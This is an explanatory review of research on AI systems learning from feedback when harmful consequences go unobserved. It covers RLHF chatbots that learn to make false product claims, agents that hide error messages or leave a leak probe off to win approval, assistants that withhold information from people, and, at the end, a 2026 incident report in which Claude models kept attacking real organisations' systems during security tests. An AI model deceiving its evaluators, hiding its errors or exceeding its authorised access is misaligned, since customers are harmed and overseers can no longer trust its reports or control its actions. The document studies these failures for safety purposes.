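Liang and colleagues trained two of Meta's smaller language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons and tested them on 1,200 new scenarios. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. When trained on immediate feedback with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. Buying a product without the needed feature scores −1, and no other outcome scores below 0, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought such a product.

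Training with partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought, lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true utility to 0.18. Direct preference optimisation gave a similar result, raising utility from −0.51 to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot model itself was the simulator, which supports the claim that the simulator need not be very accurate.

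During training with immediate feedback, the chatbot's ratings rose while its true utility fell. The theorem in the previous section predicts deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when this happens. The chatbot's false claims about product features point to deceptive inflation. Liang and colleagues did not test for overjustification.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten of the shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the share who returned it is the regret rate.

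| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although one served its customers much worse. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. More time or skill would have helped the participants very little, because they had no access to the product table. The training comparison also isolates the effect of missing information, since the same simulated customer gave both kinds of feedback and only its knowledge of the outcome differed. Both results belong mainly in the top right cell of the table.

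However, no person gave any of the training feedback. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer's judgments with people's in only ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all ten.

Partial hindsight also leaves some consequences unobserved. In one conversation, a customer who could not see the prices wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so it would count as a success under partial hindsight, although the true utility was 770 / 950, or about 0.81. The customer never learned about the cheaper dishwasher, so feedback about the outcome could not penalise the chatbot for leaving it out.

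### When the chatbot lacks the fact too

Some entries in the product table read "not specified", so neither the chatbot nor the customer can tell whether the product has the feature. In one conversation about televisions that can play 3D films, the table listed 3D capability for two televisions and "not specified" for the cheapest. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that the cheapest television's 3D capability was not specified and recommended another.

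Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how common such claims are. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The chatbot knew that the cheapest product had the required feature, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. Another language model classified the chatbot's statement about the feature. The results for Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF on immediate feedback, were as follows.

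| What the chatbot's table shows | Claims the feature is present | Says it is uncertain | Says the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the chatbot lacked the fact, it admitted uncertainty in most cases before RLHF and in fewer than one in ten afterwards. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases false or unsupported claims more when the truth is unknown than when the chatbot knows the feature is absent. This depends on how one measures the increase. The rate of positive claims rose by 64 percentage points when the truth was unknown and 56 when the feature was absent, and the odds rose about 21-fold and 16-fold respectively. But in relative terms, the rate grew more when the feature was absent, increasing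 almost sixfold, while it roughly quadrupled when the truth was unknown. The more secure finding is that the trained chatbot makes unsupported claims very often in both conditions, and more often when it has no information.

The same paper compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. Liang and colleagues estimate the belief, p, from the probability that the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. Their index is

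BI = 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y

An index near 1 means that the model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, because its claims would reliably be the opposite of its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues infer that the chatbot had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. For an unspecified feature there is no fact to report, so an honest chatbot would say that it does not know.

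Many misleading statements were literally true, like praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. An evaluator cannot catch such statements by checking each one for accuracy. A statement of this kind was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before RLHF and 0.89 after. These figures are less certain than the ones in the table, because a language model decided which statements were misleading, and people who attempted the same classification agreed only slightly more than chance.

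The unknown condition comes close to the bottom right cell, since neither party observes the feature. But the chatbot's table marks the feature as unspecified, so the chatbot has evidence that something is missing and could report it. The cleaning machine in the solvent example has no such marker for the leak. Training also mixed unspecified features with ones the chatbot could read, so the habit of making favourable claims may have spread from one kind to the other.

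None of these experiments deliberately hid a consequence from both the agent and the evaluator throughout training. Wen and colleagues' reading task came closest, but some of the shortened passages still contained the answer. The language models also had no tools for acting outside the conversation, so the harm came from people believing a false or misleading statement. By contrast, a coding agent that deletes a file causes damage whether or not anyone believes its report.

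## What changes when the agent cannot see the consequence either?

Most knowledge about consequences that neither the agent nor the evaluator can observe comes from theory, some of it indirectly, from models built for other purposes. A useful starting point is the case where only the evaluator can observe the consequence, because feedback may then make up for what the agent's sensors miss.

### Learning from the trigger

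Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent that learns from outside feedback may need to observe only the conditions that trigger a side effect, not the side effect itself. An agent without such feedback would need broad general knowledge of the world to recognise the damage.

If the evaluator can detect a side effect, seeing the trigger can be enough for the agent to learn to avoid it, as a variant of the solvent example shows. Suppose that leaks happen only where the drain has a worn seal, that 20% of drains have one, and that the evaluator has a probe that detects every leak. The cleaning machine can see the seal but not the leak. Whenever it uses solvent on a worn seal, the evaluator reports a penalty of 40. The machine can learn to connect this penalty with using solvent on worn seals, without any concept of leaking. It then uses soap on worn seals and solvent everywhere else,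 for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4.

If the machine can't see the seal either, it has to treat all drains alike. Solvent averages 2 per run and soap averages 7, so the best it can do is always use soap. However good the feedback is, it averages 2.4 less per run than it would if it could see the seal.

A hidden trigger also makes the feedback look inconsistent. The machine does the same thing in what looks like the same situation, and receives no penalty four times out of five and a penalty of 40 the fifth time. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent's sensitivity to side effects depends on how it combines such conflicting reports, and they leave open how best to combine them. Averaging the reports gives a penalty of 8, so the machine correctly chooses soap. Using the most common report gives a penalty of zero, so it chooses solvent. Using the worst report also leads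 it to choose soap, but it would do the same if only 5% of drains had worn seals, when solvent would be worth 8 and would be the better choice.

The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues compares ten methods for avoiding side effects, and five of them work only if the agent can observe the side effect. The survey's summary lists the other five as working whether or not the agent can observe it. But two of those five measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and they still assume that the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to capture that change. Eight of the ten methods also assume that a side effect always follows when its preconditions are present. This assumption can fail from the agent's point of view if its description of the world is missing a variable. For example, solvent may always leak when it meets a worn seal, but the leaks will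 look random to a machine that can't see the seal.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe environment shaping for agents whose description of the world leaves out too much. A person makes simple changes to the surroundings so that the agent's side effects happen less often, while the agent carries on with its task, unaware of them. For instance, the owner of the cleaning machine might replace the worn seals. This requires surroundings that the person can alter and an agent whose behaviour rarely changes. The person must also know about the side effect, so environment shaping can't help when nobody does.

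### Wrong feedback and wrong forecasts

The original solvent example has no probe, and neither the machine nor the evaluator can detect a leak. Harm can then arise while the machine learns from feedback or later, when it applies what it has learned.

The evaluator assigns probability b to a leak when the machine uses solvent. Solvent therefore looks worth 10 − 40b on average to the evaluator, which is more than soap's 7 whenever b is below 0.075. An evaluator with b = 0.05 values solvent at 8 and, if β = 1, prefers it to soap in about 73% of comparisons. Training turns this preference into a policy of always using solvent, which has a true average value of 2, or 5 less per run than soap.

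The evaluator's belief only has to be on the right side of the threshold. With b = 0.1, half the true rate, the evaluator still teaches the machine to use soap. So general knowledge, for example from the solvent manufacturer's safety sheet, can prevent a side effect that nobody observes in any particular run.

Suppose the machine has learned the correct value of a leak, −40, perhaps from evaluators in another building who had probes. It chooses between solvent and soap by calculating which is worth more, using its own probability q that solvent will leak. By the same arithmetic as before, it uses solvent whenever q is below 0.075. If leaks are a missing feature, so that the machine has no variable for them, it behaves as if q were zero and values solvent at the full 10. It then still loses 5 per run, even though its values are right.

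| What determines the choice | Apparent value of solvent | Choice | Loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from an evaluator with b = 0.20 | 2 | Soap | 0 |
| Feedback from an evaluator with b = 0.05 | 8 | Solvent | 5 |
| Correct cost, and a machine with q = 0.20 | 2 | Soap | 0 |
| Correct cost, and a machine with q = 0.05 | 8 | Solvent | 5 |
| Correct cost, and a machine with no variable for leaks | 10 | Solvent | 5 |

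If the feedback is wrong, somebody has to correct the evaluator's belief about leaks, but if the machine's forecast is wrong, teaching it more about how bad leaks are will do little. A machine that rates the harm of a leak at c uses solvent whenever q × c is below 3. Overseers who can't improve q could exaggerate c instead, and a value of 400 would lower the threshold for q to 0.0075. But if q is zero, no value of c will change the choice, because q × c is still zero.

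An agent's design affects which of these problems it has. Ordinary RLHF scores the visible act of using solvent. That score includes the evaluator's b and doesn't depend on the agent's own forecast, so it stays the same in a building where solvent leaks three times as often. An agent that stores the penalty for a leak separately could adapt to the new building, but only if it can forecast leaks.

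Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly observe that a side effect does not always mean an agent has the wrong goal. For example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and refused to move. The users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. Developers later added this knowledge.

### Deceptive inflation by a blind agent

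Lang and colleagues prove their theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification for an agent that sees the full state of the world. The theorem also holds for blind agents, which follows from their definitions and proof, though they do not state it.

Their proof needs only one policy that looks better than another but is truly worse, and it does not depend on what either policy observes. It therefore applies unchanged to the best-looking policy and the truly best policy in any restricted class, as long as neither is best by the other measure. One such class is the policies that act only on information the evaluator also has.

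The argument that training favours the best-looking policy also applies here, under the same assumptions, including unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state. The learned return depends only on what the evaluator observed, so reinforcement learning maximises J_obs as before, but over a smaller set of policies.

The solvent example is a case of deceptive inflation under these definitions because solvent looks better than soap and has a higher overestimation error. With b = 0.05, the evaluator values every solvent run at 8. A clean run is worth 10 and a leaking run −30, so the average overestimation error is 0.2 × 38 = 7.6 and the average underestimation error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Both errors are zero for soap if the evaluator knows that soap is harmless.

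Too much suspicion produces overjustification instead. If solvent leaked in only 2% of runs, using it would be worth 9.2, but an evaluator with b = 0.1 would value it at 6 and teach the machine to use soap. The underestimation error would fall from 3.92 to zero, but the true return would fall by 2.2. The term "overjustification" is awkward here because the machine isn't demonstrating anything to anyone.

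Comparing a blind agent with the best blind policy also separates the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by misleading feedback. In the version with worn seals, a machine that could see the seals and received accurate feedback would average 9.4. A machine that can't see them, and whose evaluator has b = 0.05, averages 2. Missing information accounts for 2.4 of the 7.4 difference, and misleading feedback accounts for the other 5. The extended theorem concerns only the loss from misleading feedback.

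The result of the driver-installation example also holds when the assistant cannot see the outcome. Lang and colleagues remark that the agent in this example makes all its decisions before any random event occurs. The assistant chooses whether to add the instruction that discards error messages, and then the installation succeeds or fails. An assistant that never learns the outcome therefore has the same policies to choose from, with the same values of J and J_obs. It learns to hide errors under the same condition, h < 5 / (5 + r).

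Blindness does prevent the assistant from deciding what to hide based on the outcome. Suppose the assistant always logs its installation attempt but can delete the entry afterwards. With p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, an assistant that can read the log would delete the entry only when the attempt had failed. A blind assistant must either always delete the entry or never delete it. If it always does, the evaluator never sees a success message and values every run at −2, assuming they interpret the shortened log as before. If it never does, the evaluator values its runs at 3.5 on average. Training would therefore teach the blind assistant not to delete the entry.

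So deceptive inflation requires neither intent nor knowledge of the truth. A blind assistant cannot see the error messages it discards. Lang and colleagues also mention a separate line of research that makes intent part of the definition of deception. By that standard the blind assistant would not be deceptive, though the evaluator would be just as wrong about its work.

The result about an evaluator who knows both the agent's exact policy and how the world works also still holds, but it becomes less useful. In the solvent example, the evaluator knows the policy exactly, because the machine either always uses solvent or always uses soap, but at b = 0.05 they still overrate solvent by 6 because they are wrong about how often it leaks. Even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can still be unable to work out the true return, because different returns can lead the evaluator to make exactly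 the same choices, whatever the agent observes.

### How an unseen cost can grow

The calculations so far hold the leak rate fixed at 20%, but training can raise it if whatever causes more leaks also improves something the evaluator can see.

Suppose the machine can raise its water pressure in four steps. Each step adds 0.5 to the visible value of cleaning with solvent and 20 percentage points to the leak rate. The evaluator has no reason to connect pressure with leaks and keeps b at 0.05, so the highest setting looks worth 12 − 2 = 10, and training selects it. Every run now leaks, so the true value is 12 − 40 = −28, and the loss compared with soap has grown from 5 to 35. This happens even if the machine cannot detect leaks, because higher pressure still earns better feedback.

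*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this effect in a general model. A state of the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward. Lang and colleagues note that a reward could omit attributes because it is based on beliefs that people formed from limited information.

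If the robot's changes converge on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and earn a higher reward, so the state would not be final. The proof depends only on which states earn more reward, so it holds even if the robot doesn't know that the unmentioned attribute exists.

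Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Along the way, true utility rises, then levels off and falls. They found that utility eventually fell whichever two attributes the reward included.

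The loss in that example is moderate because the neglected attributes can fall only to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which losses can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit within the set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. When this condition holds, optimizing any reward that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

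Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. It holds if utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The robot then keeps giving up what the person lacks to get more of what the person already has in plenty.

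These assumptions are strong, and the most important is competition for resources. If the machine's pump dripped at the same rate whatever the settings, less dripping would not interfere with cleaning, and training would not tend to make the drip worse. The model also assumes that the robot optimises its reward completely and that the person never changes it. Real training stops much earlier, and the theorem does not predict how much damage will have occurred by then. The theorem is still a reason not to estimate an unseen harm from how often it occurred before training.

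Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and both depend on somebody being able to observe the neglected attributes.

- The robot can keep every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in its reward is then a real gain. But the robot would have to hold steady a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem even without assuming that the robot is blind.
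- The person can inspect the state at regular intervals and then replace the reward or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee improvement by always rewarding the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources.

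In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but only if the person sees the whole state at each inspection. A person who can't observe leaks will not know when the reward needs to include them.

### When the assistant shares the human's goal

In RLHF, the agent's target is the evaluator's opinion. In an assistance game, by contrast, a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and the assistant has to work it out. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which both sides see only part of the world. They ask whether the assistant would ever have a reason to interfere with what the human observes. An action counts as interference if another available action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human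 more information.

One of their examples resembles the driver installation. An assistant tries to install CUDA, which succeeds half the time. Logging is off, but the assistant can switch it on first. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, which reveals its errors. It has this reason to switch logging on even if it learns no more from the log than the human does.

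This holds more generally when the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything the assistant observes from their own observations. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies, one for each side, then involves no interference, and that the human can take observations at face value. The main reason is that the human can always ignore extra information. Such an assistant never needs to hide anything, but RLHF can teach an agent with equally limited observations to hide errors.

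The cleaning machine shows the same contrast. Suppose it can switch on a probe that reports leaks after they happen. When b = 0.05, solvent looks worth 8 with the probe off, but the average falls to 2 with the probe on because the evaluator sees the leaks. The machine therefore learns from ordinary feedback to leave the probe off. If the human is unsure how often solvent leaks, an assistant that shares the human's goal has a reason to switch the probe on, because the readings help the human choose between solvent and soap in later runs.

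The result changes when the assistant has information that the human lacks. In another example, the human sees a list of available CUDA versions, but only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it has no other way to tell the human, the best assistant removes the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant does not need to interfere in this way if it has unlimited, effortless communication with the human, though they add that real communication takes effort and can fail. They also show that interference is never necessary when judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by individual actions. A human who knows the policy can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible.

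The guarantee for assistants without private information also depends on the human choosing their actions well. Emmons and colleagues describe two ways it can fail.

- The human may simply choose whatever is best for them at the moment, without trying to inform the assistant. The assistant may then disguise the options to find out what the human prefers. A channel in both directions removes this reason to interfere.
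- The human may make random errors according to the Boltzmann rule. In one example, a command has two possible settings. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, which is then worth 4 on average. With β = 1, the human averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1.

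Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses among five products and the assistant can hide some of the human's information about them. Across 30,000 trials per setting, hiding anything lowered the average reward if the assistant had no private information. The more private information it had, the more it could gain by hiding some products, although hiding too many destroyed information that only the human had. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as much as possible and in effect made the choice itself.

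A pair of policies is optimal relative to a description of the game, which includes how likely each consequence is. If the human and the cleaning machine both know that solvent leaks in 20% of runs, their best policies use soap, even though neither observes the leaks. If their shared description omits leaks, the best policies under it use solvent, and even a machine that hides nothing will use it.

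## Can the agent or its overseers notice that something is missing?

The human and the cleaning machine can't correct a shared description that omits leaks until one of them discovers that it is incomplete. Researchers have developed several ways for a learner to discover such gaps, most of which rely on a person whose behaviour reflects the missing fact.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

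Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its designers have programmed it to consider three features that people might care about: how efficiently it moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far the cup stays from a laptop. The robot assumes that a person's preferences are some weighting of these three. If the person pulls the arm away from their body to protect their clothes, no weighting explains the pull. An ordinary learning algorithm still picks the weighting that fits best, so it draws a false conclusion about how much the person cares about keeping the cup close to the table or away from the laptop.

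Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its best explanation fits. They use the Boltzmann rule from the first section, in which β measures how consistently a person picks the better option. Learners usually treat β as a fixed number. Here the robot treats it as unknown, and after each human input x it updates a joint belief about β and the weighting θ:

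new belief(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old belief(θ, β), where P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost of x under θ)

A high β for some weighting means that a person with those preferences would probably have acted as this person did. If β is low for every weighting, the person's actions look almost random whatever goal the robot assumes, and the robot treats this as a sign that a feature is missing. It can then stop and ask, ignore the input, or fall back on its earlier belief.

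Twelve people guided a real arm by hand to test the method on demonstrations.

- When they kept the cup away from the laptop, a feature the robot had, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led it to the right weighting with high confidence.
- When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, its confidence was low for every weighting.
- From a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded from such a route, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.
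- When they kept the cup close to the table, a known feature, most people lowered it gradually, although the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration was therefore hard to interpret, but all twelve together pointed to the right feature.

The third result matters most for side effects. If a known feature happens to vary with a missing one, the missing feature goes unnoticed and the robot becomes confident in a wrong conclusion.

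For physical corrections, the robot estimates β by comparing the force a person used with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the only known feature is height above the table, most of the effort someone spends twisting the arm to level the cup counts as wasted. In a second study, twelve other people corrected the arm during four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what people wanted than a fixed β did (p = 0.001), and the two versions did equally well when it had the feature. But participants did not rate either version significantly better at completing the task. Detecting that a feature was missing kept the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but did not show it what the person wanted.

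Bobu and colleagues also warn that the signal weakens as models become more flexible. A model with many features can explain almost any single input, and only a large and varied set of inputs would show that no single explanation fits them all. They tested robots whose models had just a few features, so their results provide little evidence about large neural networks.

### Teaching the missing feature

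Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, it can request help learning it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests "feature traces" whenever β falls below a threshold. To teach distance from the laptop, a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot then trains a small neural network whose output falls from about 1 to about 0 along the trace.

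A trace contains much more information than a single correction because every pair of states in it provides a comparison. Traces in the main experiment averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length give 10 × (39 × 38 / 2) = 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that match the starts and ends of different traces. The robot then returns to the correction it could not explain and works out how much the person cares about the new feature.

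In three tasks, each with one missing feature, this method learned a more accurate reward than a standard method that learned from whole demonstrations, even though the standard method had more data. Twelve people unfamiliar with the system also taught features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' features than to an untrained network's, and the difference from the experts' features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

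The method assumes that people know what they were trying to correct, and the study told participants which features to teach. Distance from the laptop was missing from the robot's list of features, but the robot could calculate it from its sensor readings, which already included the positions of its joints and of the laptop. Nobody could give a feature trace for the solvent leak, because nobody could tell which states to start from.

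*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations collected in advance. The person first teaches each feature separately, then teaches how the features combine. Because this teaching isn't prompted by a correction the robot can't explain, the person has to know beforehand which features the robot needs.

### Predicting where the blind spots are

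An agent that can't acquire the missing feature may still be able to predict where it will need help. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) describe a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car can't tell whether an ambulance is present, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as a situation, as the agent perceives it, that matches at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable.

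An oracle is a person or system that sees the real situation and tells the agent whether its actions are acceptable. A single report of an unacceptable action proves that a blind spot exists, but favourable reports can't rule one out, however many the agent receives. If an action is harmful in 1% of the situations that look alike to the agent, there is still about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it will receive 100 favourable reports in a row.

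The agent uses these reports to train a classifier that predicts blind spots in new situations. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that cannot recognise ambulances might still notice that a vehicle is unusually large or has an unusual colour.

One test used a modified version of *FlappyBird*, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Some pipes were copper, and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them. The agent could not perceive what a pipe was made of, but a simulated oracle could. Once the classifier was trained, the agent asked the oracle what to do whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The results below are for an oracle that objected only to seriously bad actions.

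| When the agent asked for help | Reward | Share of decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing disagreements | −373 | 5% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections of the agent's own play | −125 | 14% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking. Demonstrations with a review did worse than no help. In the demonstrations, the oracle flew low near copper pipes, so it never entered the dangerous positions that the agent's own policy would reach. The oracle also accepted the agent's different choices early in the approach, so the agent stopped asking for help there and flew too high. An expert who behaves well may therefore never show the agent the side effects that the agent's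 own behavior would cause.

### When the feedback fits perfectly

Corrections, feature traces and oracle reports all come from someone reacting to a fact the learner doesn't know. If the evaluator doesn't know it either, there is no reaction to learn from, as in the cleaning machine example.

Suppose the machine has no variable for leaks or worn seals, and an evaluator with a probe in the drain rates each solvent run, giving 10 to clean runs and −30 to the 20% that leak. The machine can assign only one value to solvent, and the best fit is the average, 2. That is off by 8 for clean runs and 32 for leaking ones, so the typical error is 16 points (the square root of 0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32²). An error this large suggests that the machine's description leaves something out.

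Suppose, as before, that an evaluator has no probe, thinks 5% of runs leak, and rates every run at 8. The machine learns this value and predicts every later rating exactly, so its prediction error is zero even though the value is wrong. Judged by fit alone, this evaluator is a better teacher than one with a probe. More ratings would not correct the value, because the machine would receive the same ratings if solvent never leaked and was worth only 8.

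In general, if the ratings depend only on facts that the learner also represents, a sufficiently flexible learner can reproduce them regardless of what else happened. There is then no misfit to give the learner a reason to ask for help.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, study a case closer to this one because the human helper has blind spots too. In their driving simulation, the agent has never encountered ambulances and the human has never driven near trucks. The system predicts how likely each is to be in a blind spot and gives control to whichever is less likely to be. In both test games, this scored nearly as high as the best possible division of control.

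If the human and the agent would act differently, and the human appears to be using a feature that the agent ignored, the system records a blind spot for the agent. If they would act alike, it treats either of them as fit to act. Two drivers who both fail to notice the same hazard will often act alike, so the system can miss a blind spot that the human and the agent share.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that they do not handle joint blind spots, and their equations assume there are none. They divide the world into human blind spots, agent blind spots and situations that are safe with either driver, whose shares must add up to 1. Suppose 20% of the simulator's situations reveal a human blind spot and 20% of the human's demonstrations reveal an agent blind spot. The equations then assign one sixth of the world to each kind of blind spot and two thirds to the safe category, even if some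 of that two thirds is dangerous with either driver.

### Adding a second evaluator

Overseers could add a second evaluator, such as another AI model. This helps less the more often the two evaluators miss the same harmful side effects.

| Correlation between their misses | Both miss the harm | Only one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0% |

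Overseers can investigate the cases in the last column, because the evaluators disagree. They can't count the cases in the middle column, because both evaluators approve the run and nobody looks further. As the correlation rises, disagreements become rarer and more harm goes unnoticed. Overseers therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether two evaluators are excellent or share every error.

A second evaluator with different information is more likely to make different errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of cameras, which detect colour, and lidar, a laser sensor that detects shape but not colour. Information can also matter more than which language model does the judging, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

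A more capable model given the same incomplete log may better estimate how often leaks happen, for instance by accounting for a solvent that damages rubber seals. But it can't identify which runs leaked if a leak doesn't change the log.

### Caution about unfamiliar situations

An agent can also look for situations its designers did not have in mind, which does not require anyone to react at the time. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those terrains and tests it where there is no lava. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it drives straight across, because the reward does not penalise lava.

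Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that she was likely to write a given reward to the extent that it led to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses. No route in training crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. Weights of −100, 0 and +100 therefore explain the designer's choice of reward equally well, and seeing that reward does not change the robot's belief about lava. The robot can detect that it is uncertain about the lava weight, and a cautious planner takes a detour.

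They also tested a harder version in which the designer had built no lava detector. The robot had only raw sensor readings, which followed a different pattern for each terrain, and it still avoided lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, one indicating grass and the other a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

This method would still work with an evaluator who had never heard of lava. But the new situation has to look new, and the robot has to know what the training environment contained. A cleaning machine trained only on new seals could become cautious when it first detected a worn one. If it can't see seals, a leaking run looks the same as a clean one, so nothing seems unfamiliar. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method does not scale to large, complex settings, as its inventors acknowledge. Most unfamiliar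 things are also harmless, and a cautious agent would avoid those too.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Several of these difficulties arose in a real case in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional computer network, and were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, and neither company knew about it.

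Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that affected real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it disclosed the incidents had not noticed anything.

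The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Affected runs | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real; in two runs, reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued, and never revisited the decision |
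| Internal research model | 1 | Decided late in the run that its target was real and unconnected with the exercise | Stopped |

The internal model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models worked on different fictional scenarios and saw different evidence, and two of them appear in only one affected run each. The four Opus 4.7 runs suggest that copies of one model can repeat the same error, but those runs also shared misleading instructions.

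Anthropic, assessing its own products, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. When it published the account, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts. A correction on 3 August changed only the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident.

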